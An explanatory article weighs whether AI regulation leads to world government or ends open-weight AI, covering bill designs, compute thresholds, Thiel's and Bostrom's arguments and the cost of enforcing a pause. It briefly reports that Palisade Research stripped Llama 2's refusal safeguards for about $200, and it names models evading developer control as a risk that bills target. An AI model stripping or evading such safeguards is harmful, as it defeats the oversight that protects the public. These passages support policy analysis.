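# Does AI regulation lead to world government or end open-source AI?

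## What do the two claims say, and what kinds of regulation are they about?

AI regulation is the set of binding rules on how companies and individuals build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train most of them. People who want rules for these models fear that someone will use one to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that a model will escape its developer's control. The European Union has had a general AI law, the AI Act, since 2024. The US Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, though several bills were in circulation.

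Opponents of AI regulation often claim either that it leads to a world government or that it would end open-source AI, the models that anyone can download and run. Both claims came up in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Vice President JD Vance asked on the All-In podcast why the people at the frontier saw the solution in "a one-world governance structure for artificial intelligence" (NDTV, *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*). The investor Peter Thiel had already warned in his lectures that fear of AI could lead to "one-world government" regulation (Deseret News, 2025).

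### The claims in a strong and a weak form

The first claim is that if states regulate AI, they will end up under a world government, meaning one authority above all states that can make binding law and enforce it against states and individuals. The strong form of the claim covers any serious AI regulation, including national laws, while the weak form covers only some kinds. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, is closer to the weak form. He discusses strong global regulation of powerful AI, which supporters often call a pause. He thinks that even a milder regime, which only managed who may build the most powerful systems and how, would "in effect require a world government". He does not extend the point to ordinary legal liability, which he describes as the usual remedy where law is available.

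The second claim is that if states regulate AI, people will no longer be able to publish AI models for others to download and run. Townhall's opinion column *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) comes near the strong form. It argues that open development depends on having no central gatekeeper, so it stops working once government requires one. The weak form is more common. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Kevin Xu and a co-author fear that future rules might restrict or ban open source, perhaps unintentionally. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, drew similar fears.

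The strong forms of the claims are only worth testing if "serious" has a fixed meaning. Otherwise, someone could dismiss any rule that didn't have the predicted result as not serious. The natural definition is a modest one, that a serious rule binds developers or users and carries a penalty for breaking it.

### What "leads to" can mean

People who say that regulation leads to something may mean that a rule cannot achieve its purpose without that result. Hanson's phrase "in effect require" expresses this type of claim, as does the Townhall argument about gatekeepers. One workable design that achieves the rule's purpose without the result would refute such a claim.

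They may instead mean that adopting the rule makes the result more likely, through steps that might not happen. Hanson also argues this way when he says that regulatory agencies have often widened their scope and that an AI agency might come to cover most software and hardware. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a milder claim of this kind, that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Such claims can be stronger or weaker, and history and data are far more relevant to them than to a claim that the rule logically requires the result.

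The remaining sense is political pretext, the charge that people propose a rule to get the result but give some other reason in public. The Times Leader editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* treats the AI companies' call for oversight as regulatory capture, in which established firms use regulation to protect their market position. Xu and his co-author use the word "pretext" to describe rivalry with China as a reason to regulate open source. Vance said that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest, and that the call for rules was "not about regulatory capture". A charge of pretext is about motives, which don't determine a law's effects. Whether sincere or cynical, a legislator may write a law that ruins open development or one that doesn't affect it.

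The senses are easy to confuse, and Townhall's column uses all three within a few paragraphs. It describes a campaign by the big laboratories against open-source AI (pretext), costs that only the largest firms can afford (causal tendency), and a form of development whose "very nature" rules out a gatekeeper (logical requirement).

### Six kinds of rule

"Regulation" is as vague as "leads to". Current proposals fall into six kinds, and a single bill may combine several.

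Disclosure duties require a developer to publish or report information about its models but let the developer decide whether to release them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026, contains an example. Large frontier developers would have to write, follow and publish a framework for how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their models against theft and respond to incidents, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

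Outside audits add a check by someone the developer does not employ. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the two representatives' plan would require a large developer to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", give it enough access to company materials, and let it report to a federal centre for AI standards. Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill in Congress with a similar arrangement. According to CNA, the laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

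Liability for harm makes a developer or user answer in court after damage has occurred. The policy paper *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* gives an example in which a nonprofit publishes an image model, a stranger uses it to make sexual images of a person who did not consent, and the law holds the stranger liable. Senate negotiators have discussed a related rule, a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), so an official could act on the duty before anyone had been harmed.

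Release approval gives an authority the power to refuse or block the release of a model. In the stricter design, developers need permission to release any model. Idaho State Journal's *The only thing we have to fear is government AI intervention itself*, which opposes the idea, reports that Representative Ro Khanna of California has called for an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, whose experts would judge whether advanced systems are safe. In the looser design, developers may release a model unless the authority intervenes. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's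 controls.

Some bills would apply after a model is released. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the FRONTIER Act includes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. The AI Kill Switch Act, covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident.

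A national moratorium is one country's ban on training or developing models above some limit, for a fixed or open-ended period. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has its rules in place. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

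A worldwide moratorium applies the same kind of limit in every country. The last provision of the Sanders and Casar proposal aims for one. It would commit the United States to seek international agreements, and to use tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". By itself, the provision would set only American policy. The moratorium would begin only when other states joined, for instance through a treaty requiring each to ban such systems on its own territory.

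### Training compute and compute thresholds

Most of these proposals are meant for a few large developers, so they need some measure of size. A common one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about 116 days.

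Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a model's abilities can be observed only once the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for those abilities, and bills also use dollar thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Thresholds can also change after enactment. The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible under secretary raise its thresholds by rule.

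### Model weights and why nobody can take them back

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program turns a question into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights over and over until the answers are good. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. In its 2024 review of AI law, the research group Convergence Analysis called training the most expensive part of development.

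An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so that others can download, run and modify it. An open-source model, strictly speaking, comes with the weights, the code and enough information about the training data, all free to use, study and change. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that open weights let people run the model themselves, while true open source lets them build a similar one. Meta's Llama 2 was open-weight, since Meta released the weights but not the training data or training code. Few people keep to this distinction in debate. Xu and his co-author write of open-source AI as existing "mostly in the form of open weight models", and the claim that regulation will end open-source AI is usually about open weights.

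A closed model stays on servers that its developer owns or rents, and users send it requests over the internet. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can keep records, refuse requests, close accounts, quickly fix a fault for all users, or switch the model off.

Publishing the weights removes that point of contact. Each download is a complete copy that runs without a connection to the developer, sends nothing back, and keeps working if the developer deletes the original file. Any company with servers can offer the model to its own customers, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains, and individuals can run it on their own machines. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) therefore starts from the premise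 that after publication "developers lose control". If ordered to suspend a model, the developer of a closed model can turn it off, but the developer of an open one can only stop distributing copies.

People also modify the copies or train them further, producing what are called derivative models. A derivative may lack the original's safeguards, because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also stored in its weights. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, whose group stripped the safeguards from Llama 2, put the cost at around $200 for the largest version, in an interview quoted by Convergence Analysis. Most derivatives have ordinary purposes, such as working in a particular language or trade. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, in a summer 2026 report cited in Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena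 a proteger a la humanidad*.

### The steps from national law to world government

Several arrangements fall between a law in one country and a government over all countries. The table lists them in order of how much power the state gives up.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rule and who enforces it | What the state gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National law | One state does both | Nothing; it can repeal the law when it likes |
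| Parallel national laws | Several states pass similar laws and each enforces its own | No legal power, though it may feel pressure to keep in step |
| Treaty | States agree on a rule and each carries it out at home | The freedom to change the rule alone while it remains a party |
| Treaty with an inspecting agency | As with a treaty, but an agency checks and reports | In addition, control over who may look inside certain facilities |
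| Supranational body | Common institutions make law, sometimes against a member's vote; members do most of the enforcing | In addition, the final word on the subjects it has transferred |
| World government | One authority makes law for everyone and enforces it | In addition, the right to leave and the last word on the use of force |

A treaty, with or without an agency, creates an international regime, which is a set of rules that states agree on and carry out themselves. The agency's job is verification, or checking that each party is keeping the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. Its inspectors visit sites and report what they find, but they cannot arrest anyone or close a plant. Hanson writes that most global regulators so far have had powers "to scold or nudge".

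The European Union goes further. Its regulations apply directly in every member country, even one whose government voted against them, and national courts must set aside national laws that conflict with them. The European Commission can fine companies in some fields, such as competition. But the Union has no army, relies on national police, and lets members leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. A world government in the full sense would have its own army and police, would not let members leave, and would include every state.

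A state can stop at any row of the table or go back up, though the causal version of the first claim asserts that one arrangement pushes states towards the next. Vance's words don't make clear which row he meant, since people use "governance" for both treaties and governments. One step in the proposal he was reacting to, in a passage that the Times Leader editorial quotes, was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. The table has no row for that step, which Amodei wanted, because the agreement would be between firms.

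## Who argues that AI regulation ends in world government, and on what grounds?

The best-known advocate of the claim that AI regulation leads to world government is Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and funded Vance's Senate campaign. He argues in religious terms, but most of his argument is political, and readers can follow it without sharing his faith. US officials object to global AI rules on national sovereignty grounds. A few thinkers believe AI safety requires a world authority and want one.

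### Thiel's argument

Thiel set out the argument in an interview recorded in October 2024 by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. He has since developed it in private lectures in San Francisco, Rome and Nashville, and in two essays written with Sam Wolfe for First Things, *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) and *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026). His subject is the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy gains power shortly before the end of the world. Thiel says the Antichrist could be a person, a type or a system. In political terms, he means the ruler of a "one-world state" or the state itself.

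He starts from a gap in two old works of fiction, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic politician takes over the whole world, but neither author explains how he does it. Thiel thinks that the atomic bomb supplied the explanation. Before 1945 nobody feared a weapon that could end civilisation, so nobody could use that fear to win power. The rest of his argument runs roughly as follows:

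1. People come to fear that technology will destroy them, through nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change or AI.
2. A leader or movement promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel has nothing against either, but he thinks people will give up far more for them when the alternative is Armageddon than they would have in 1750.
3. A dangerous technology could come from anywhere, so the promise seems to require an authority with worldwide reach. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, Thiel says, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
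4. The authority becomes a tyranny that nobody can escape, and it stops scientific progress.

Thiel gives practical reasons for expecting a world state to be tyrannical. An American who dislikes high taxes can move to Texas or Florida, but a subject of a world state would have nowhere to go, as in "East Germany with no escape". No outside power could check the state either. He also expects that people in a society without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth, making the society more autocratic. The world state might also fail to provide safety. In his reading of the Bible, the Antichrist comes first, the world state fails, and Armageddon follows anyway.

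Thiel doesn't conclude that countries should simply accept the risk of catastrophe. Campaigners for world government after the Second World War used the slogan "One world or none", which leaves only one acceptable answer. Thiel rephrases the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" so that people will dislike both options and look for a third, and the 2025 essay answers "Neither". He says little about what the third option is. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he declined to give his San Francisco audience a "systematic formula". In *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, Motycka complained that after about six hours of lectures in Nashville, Thiel had still not delivered what he promised.

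In the Hoover interview, Thiel said that countries could keep negotiating trade treaties, provided that their negotiators didn't believe in free trade and held out for good terms. This is the clearest sign that he didn't think every international agreement leads to a world state. His later position may be broader. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes him as treating efforts to rein in AI as a path to centralised control. But its quotations are mostly about the motives of people who want regulation, so it is hard to tell how much of the broader claim is in Thiel's own words.

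Thiel also argues that part of a world state already exists. He told his San Francisco audience that tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions make up an "Antichrist-like system", and he pointed to the Patriot Act and to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. He said states built it "under cover of relative peace and safety", in a recording quoted in The Daily Beast's *Vance’s Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are ‘Sleepwalking Into Armageddon’*.

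This is his best evidence. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, shows how quickly a frightened country can extend its controls well beyond its borders. But no world authority runs the financial system. The United States has so much influence over it because banks everywhere need dollars, and other states take part through their own laws and treaties. If AI rules developed the same way, the likely result would be American dominance.

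Thiel thinks the United States could itself become the world state. He calls it both "ground zero of the one-world state" and ground zero of the resistance. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, agrees in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* and warns that a country which set out to restrain the Antichrist could become it. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver draws a different lesson from the same danger. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), he rejects Thiel's idea that Christians need a katechon, the Greek word for a restraining power, in the form of a political power that holds back world government.

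### Whom he names, and what Bostrom wrote

In San Francisco, Thiel described Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". The description doesn't fit Yudkowsky well. He has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone, and in a 2023 article in *Time* he asked states to agree to shut down large training runs and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. That proposal is drastic, but the states would enforce it themselves, without a world government.

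Bostrom fits the description better. In the Hoover interview, the host, Peter Robinson, read out a line from Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom wrote that problems of international coordination need "effective global governance". Thiel later paraphrased Bostrom as wanting "effective world government with extremely effective policing" and wanting to prevent people from having views that are too diverse.

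Most of this comes from Bostrom's paper. He considers what could stabilise a world in which some technology would, by default, devastate civilisation, and lists four possibilities: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. But Thiel changed "governance" to "government", a word that implies a single ruler. Thiel's remark about diverse views is also looser than the original, since Bostrom was concerned with the few people in any large population who would use such a technology to destroy. Thiel also left out that Bostrom was asking what would help if the world is vulnerable in this way, and did not claim to know that it is.

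Thiel's targets in 2026 were more political. In Nashville he said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV had taken up AI because it is unpopular and opposing it would make them more popular. At a festival in Aspen he called the pope an inadvertent "Chinese communist agent" for wanting AI regulation, according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026). This accusation fits poorly with the argument about world government, because Western rules would help China only if China stayed outside them, and a world state would bind China too.

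The 2026 essay is about Pope Benedict XVI and a rival theologian, Hans Küng, who hoped that agreement among religions would bring peace among nations. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and doesn't discuss regulating it. Its press coverage suggests that it contains much more about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents it as a portrait of a leader who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes" and uses existential risk to justify his authority. Thiel makes his case against AI regulation mostly in interviews and leaked recordings.

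### Crises and the growth of the state

*Reason* compares Thiel's warning with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a book by the economic historian Robert Higgs that Thiel doesn't cite. Higgs studied the growth of the US government in the twentieth century, especially during the two world wars and the Depression. He found a ratchet effect, in which the government expanded in each emergency and then shrank only part of the way back.

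According to Higgs, the public demands action in an emergency, and officials often prefer direct controls, such as conscription and price limits, because voters notice the burden less than they would notice a tax. When the emergency ends, the new agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts, and the public has grown used to the new powers. For example, in 1943 Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do.

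Higgs's ratchet supports the early part of Thiel's argument better than anything Thiel offers himself. It makes two things plausible: that Congress would create a powerful agency after an AI disaster, and that the agency would outlast the alarm and take on new tasks, as Hanson fears. But the ratchet works inside one country. Each crisis made the federal government stronger, and a stronger national government has more to lose by giving power away. For example, the United States came out of the Second World War with a far larger federal government, and it joined the United Nations with a veto in the Security Council.

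### The sovereignty objection

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. He rejected such efforts again at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Kratsios objected to who would make the rules. He didn't predict that national rules would turn into global ones, and a government could share his view and still regulate AI heavily at home. There are good reasons for this view even if national rules never lead to global ones. American voters can remove members of Congress but not the staff of an international agency, and a rule that suits most countries may be costly for the one with the most AI companies. The administration also didn't reject all international verification.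 In the same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI for verification.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, links the sovereignty objection to the fear of tyranny. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that worldwide controls strict enough to stop dangerous AI would threaten freedom and probably fail. He prefers looser cooperation, in which governments, companies and professional bodies keep talking and develop shared norms. His argument is a reason to oppose a global ban, but not a reason to expect that a national law would lead to one.

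### People who accept the link

Some people agree that safety requires a world authority but draw the opposite conclusion. Their reasoning goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common ruler can't trust one another, so even a peaceful person has reason to strike first in case the neighbours do. His solution was for everyone to submit to a sovereign with the power to punish.

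States have no common ruler either, but Hobbes did not think they needed one. He noted that rulers protect their subjects' work even while preparing for war, so hostility between states causes less misery than hostility between individuals. The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra extends Hobbes's argument for a common ruler to states in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022).

Applied to AI, the argument starts with each government's fear that a rival will be the first to build a system that gives it a decisive advantage. So each one hurries, even if all would prefer to go slowly. Governments can't rely on each other's promises to slow down when nobody can punish those who break them, so they need a common power to enforce them. And if a runaway AI could destroy a country, a national ruler could no longer protect anyone's work, and Hobbes's reason for leaving states alone would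 no longer hold.

The argument's weak point is its claim that only a common power could enforce the promise. Hobbes was thinking of many individuals, any of whom could kill another while he slept. Only a few states can train frontier models. They deal with each other repeatedly, spy on each other, and can retaliate with tariffs, sanctions or their own AI programmes. That may be enough to sustain an agreement without a ruler, provided each state can detect cheating in time.

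The same reasoning was common after Hiroshima. The 2025 essay quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as agreeing that there could be no permanent peace without world government. Robinson presented Thiel with a more recent version from the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who favours very large governments if they follow Christian ethics and leave each problem to the smallest unit that can solve it. Thiel answered that a city like Palo Alto can't decide about nuclear weapons or the climate, so too much power would end up at the top.

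Thiel and the Hobbesians agree that people who fear a technology enough have a reason to want a world authority, but they disagree about whether living under one would be worse than the danger from the technology.

### How likely is each step?

People fear AI, and politicians gain votes by promising to protect people from what they fear. The early part of Thiel's argument depends only on these two facts.

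A promise of safety could also lead to a worldwide authority because a single country that stays outside can defeat an effort to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. How much control the authority would need depends on what it takes to build such an AI. The authority might have to monitor keystrokes if a programmer could do it on a laptop, but it could monitor data centres instead if the work took thousands of specialised chips. This reasoning applies only to rules that try to prevent something everywhere. For example, a court judgment that makes a developer pay for harm in Ohio is useful to the victim regardless of the law in Shanghai.

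Thiel's argument is weakest on how a world state would come about. He explains why frightened people might want one, but not why the American and Chinese governments would both agree to obey it. Governments that fear AI also fear each other, which gives them a reason to keep their armies. He notes in his own essay that the campaign for "one world" stalled when the Cold War began, although fear of nuclear war was intense. One state might instead conquer the rest, perhaps with the help of AI, but then regulation wouldn't be the cause.

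If a world state existed, Thiel would have good grounds for expecting tyranny, since nobody could leave and no rival could restrain it. The claim that it would also stop science is more doubtful. Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why a tyrant who owed his power to technology would start to fear it. Perhaps he would keep it for himself and forbid it to others. In the Japanese comic *One Piece*, which the 2025 essay discusses at length, the World Government does this by using a superweapon while suppressing other inventions.

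One unlikely step can make the whole sequence unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four steps has a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones do: fear leads to a promise of safety, the promise leads to a demand for world authority, states create that authority, and it becomes a tyranny. The chance of the whole sequence is about 24%. If the chance that states create the authority is only 5%, the total falls below 2%.

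Thiel could correctly reply that even a 2% chance of permanent tyranny is worth worrying about. But people who want AI regulation often argue in the same way, from a small chance of an irreversible disaster. Choosing between the two dangers requires some idea of how likely each is and how much a given rule changes the odds. Thiel doesn't offer estimates in the Hoover interview, but says people should be "way more worried" about the Antichrist because nobody else is. Neglect may be a reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. It also isn't obvious that people neglect this one. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* summarises an analysis by David Gibson of Fordham University, who points out that Americans have been preoccupied with the end times from the Great Awakenings to the *Left Behind* novels.

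### Thiel's investments

Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". He argues that Palantir's business depends on light oversight of surveillance technology, and that the AI companies in Thiel's network also benefit from permissive rules. Lichtenberg grants that Thiel may be sincere.

Thiel's interests are a reason to check what he reports, including his descriptions of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but they can't show whether fear of AI would lead states to create a world government. The same argument from someone with no investments would have the same strengths and gaps. Thiel's interests are also mixed, because Palantir sells software to governments and a global surveillance state could be a very good customer. According to *Reason*, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's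 technology.

Apart from Thiel's money, Lichtenberg also objects that nobody can discuss any AI rule in good faith if the people who regulate AI are said to serve the Antichrist. Thiel's language groups a law that makes developers publish safety reports with a worldwide ban, although only the ban would need a global authority.

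## Would a lasting halt to AI development need a global police power?

A worldwide moratorium is the most likely of the six kinds of rule to need a world authority, because it fails if anyone carries on developing AI. Enforcement might at first mean only watching data centres, but it would have to extend further as training got cheaper, so a long halt would require more police power than a short one. Bostrom set out the general problem in 2019. Matthew Barnett applied it to AI in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI development, arguing that an indefinite halt would probably need a worldwide police state.

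### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. He thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

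The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

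- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

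He then separates four types of vulnerability, which need different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something destructive | Nuclear arsenals that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance that can bind states |
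| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance, usually without close surveillance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends to release | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever goes first |

Preventive policing means catching people while they prepare an attack, because the threat of punishment won't deter some of them. To show what this could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI software watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would have to be strong too, because one country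 that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others.

Bostrom mentions AI only briefly, as a possible source of the type 2a problem. In a race to build superintelligent machines, the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. The actors in such a race are few and powerful, so the remedy is an agreement that binds them, and making ordinary people wear cameras around their necks would do little to help. He also thinks stronger domestic surveillance could make conflicts between states worse, because modern states have used their control over their populations to fight larger wars.

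He doesn't recommend building a world government or the Panopticon. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That possibility is a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, but he doesn't weigh it against the dangers. One danger he names is that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. His practical suggestions are modest, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of key materials.

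The global authority he has in mind is also narrower than a world government in the usual sense. It would need to prevent only the worst disasters and could leave states alone on everything else. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would do just as well. The narrow scope offers limited reassurance, because an authority that can override any state on one subject must be stronger than every state on that subject.

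### Matthew Barnett's argument

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that only a few states and companies will be able to build dangerous AI systems at first, but eventually almost anyone will. In Bostrom's terms, which Barnett doesn't use, AI will move from type 2a to type 1. Barnett defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He defines advanced AI as AI that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual work. He put the chance of such a pause at between 10% and 50%.

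He begins with the reward for breaking the agreement. AI that can replace human labour would greatly expand a country's effective workforce, so a country that built it while others abstained might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Without strong global coordination, he expects some country to build it. If some countries refused to join the agreement, the others might have to go to war to make them join.

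He compares the problem to tax havens. Most governments want to keep taxes on capital high, but any country that offers a low rate attracts money from the others, and repeated international efforts haven't ended the practice. He thinks the gain from AI would be much larger, so a ban would be harder to sustain.

The comparison is weaker for small countries than he suggests. Large countries lose revenue to tax havens, but the havens don't threaten their citizens' lives, and some of their companies and wealthy voters benefit from them. If the American and Chinese governments believed that a laboratory in a small country might kill their people, they would have a much stronger reason to close it. The comparison works better for the United States and China, since neither could easily force the other to stop developing AI.

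The rest of Matthew Barnett's argument is about cost. He reasons that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, based on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. A brain performing 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about 30 years. In 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. He adds that the finished system would be cheap to copy and might run on consumer devices, since the brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts.

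The figure of 10^24 doesn't count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure a brain starts life with. Nobody knows whether engineers can find an equally good starting point, or how long it would take them. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, only on the cost of building a dangerous system falling until governments can no longer control such systems by watching a few large buildings.

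He gives two reasons to expect this. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the price of hardware by 1,000%, he says, a decade of ordinary progress might cancel the increase. Developers also find better algorithms, which need less computation for the same performance. He cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that in computer vision, where AI interprets images, the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months.

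He thinks better algorithms are especially hard to ban because researchers find them in small experiments and share them online. To stop this, a government would have to monitor and punish what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He concludes that "plausibly the only way" to sustain a pause for more than a few decades is a global police state.

Matthew Barnett limits this conclusion to an indefinite pause, and says he is quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief one. He writes that "many forms of AI regulation may be desirable" even if a long pause isn't, and he is sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance and to licences for deploying powerful systems. He calls the conclusion about a police state uncertain, because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate. He doesn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state, and he would accept one himself if an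 AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023, when GPT-4 was his main example of a capable model, he thought the evidence fell well short of that.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

A simple formula shows how much depends on the rates:

C(t) = C0 / (h × a)^t

C0 is the cost today of training a model with a given level of ability, and C(t) is the cost of reaching the same level after t years. Each year, hardware becomes h times cheaper, and better algorithms divide the computation needed by a. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, the middle of Matthew Barnett's range, h is about 1.32. If the computation needed halves every nine months, a is about 2.5.

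The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at a training run of 10^26 operations. At his 2023 price, such a run would cost about $100 million, a convenient value for C0. If a is 3, the cost falls by a factor of 1.32 × 3 = 3.96 each year and about 974 over five years, to roughly $100,000.

The table repeats the calculation for several values of a. The third column shows how many chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 it would take to finish the run within a year. These counts are for chips working at full speed, which they don't do in practice, so the real numbers would be higher.

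| Yearly gain from algorithms (a) | Cost after five years | H100-speed chips needed after five years | Years until the run costs $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | $3,200 | 1 | about 6 |
| 3 | $100,000 | 13 | about 8 |
| 2.5 | $250,000 | 31 | about 10 |
| 1.5 | $3.3 million | about 420 | about 17 |
| 1 (no progress) | $25 million | about 3,200 | about 41 |

None of these values of a is certain. The 2.5 comes from computer vision, and Matthew Barnett notes that the estimate behind it is very uncertain. Language models may improve faster or slower, so the table covers a wide range. The range matters greatly for enforcement, because an inspector can find 3,200 specialised chips running for a year in one building, if only by their electricity use, while a single chip could be in anyone's spare room.

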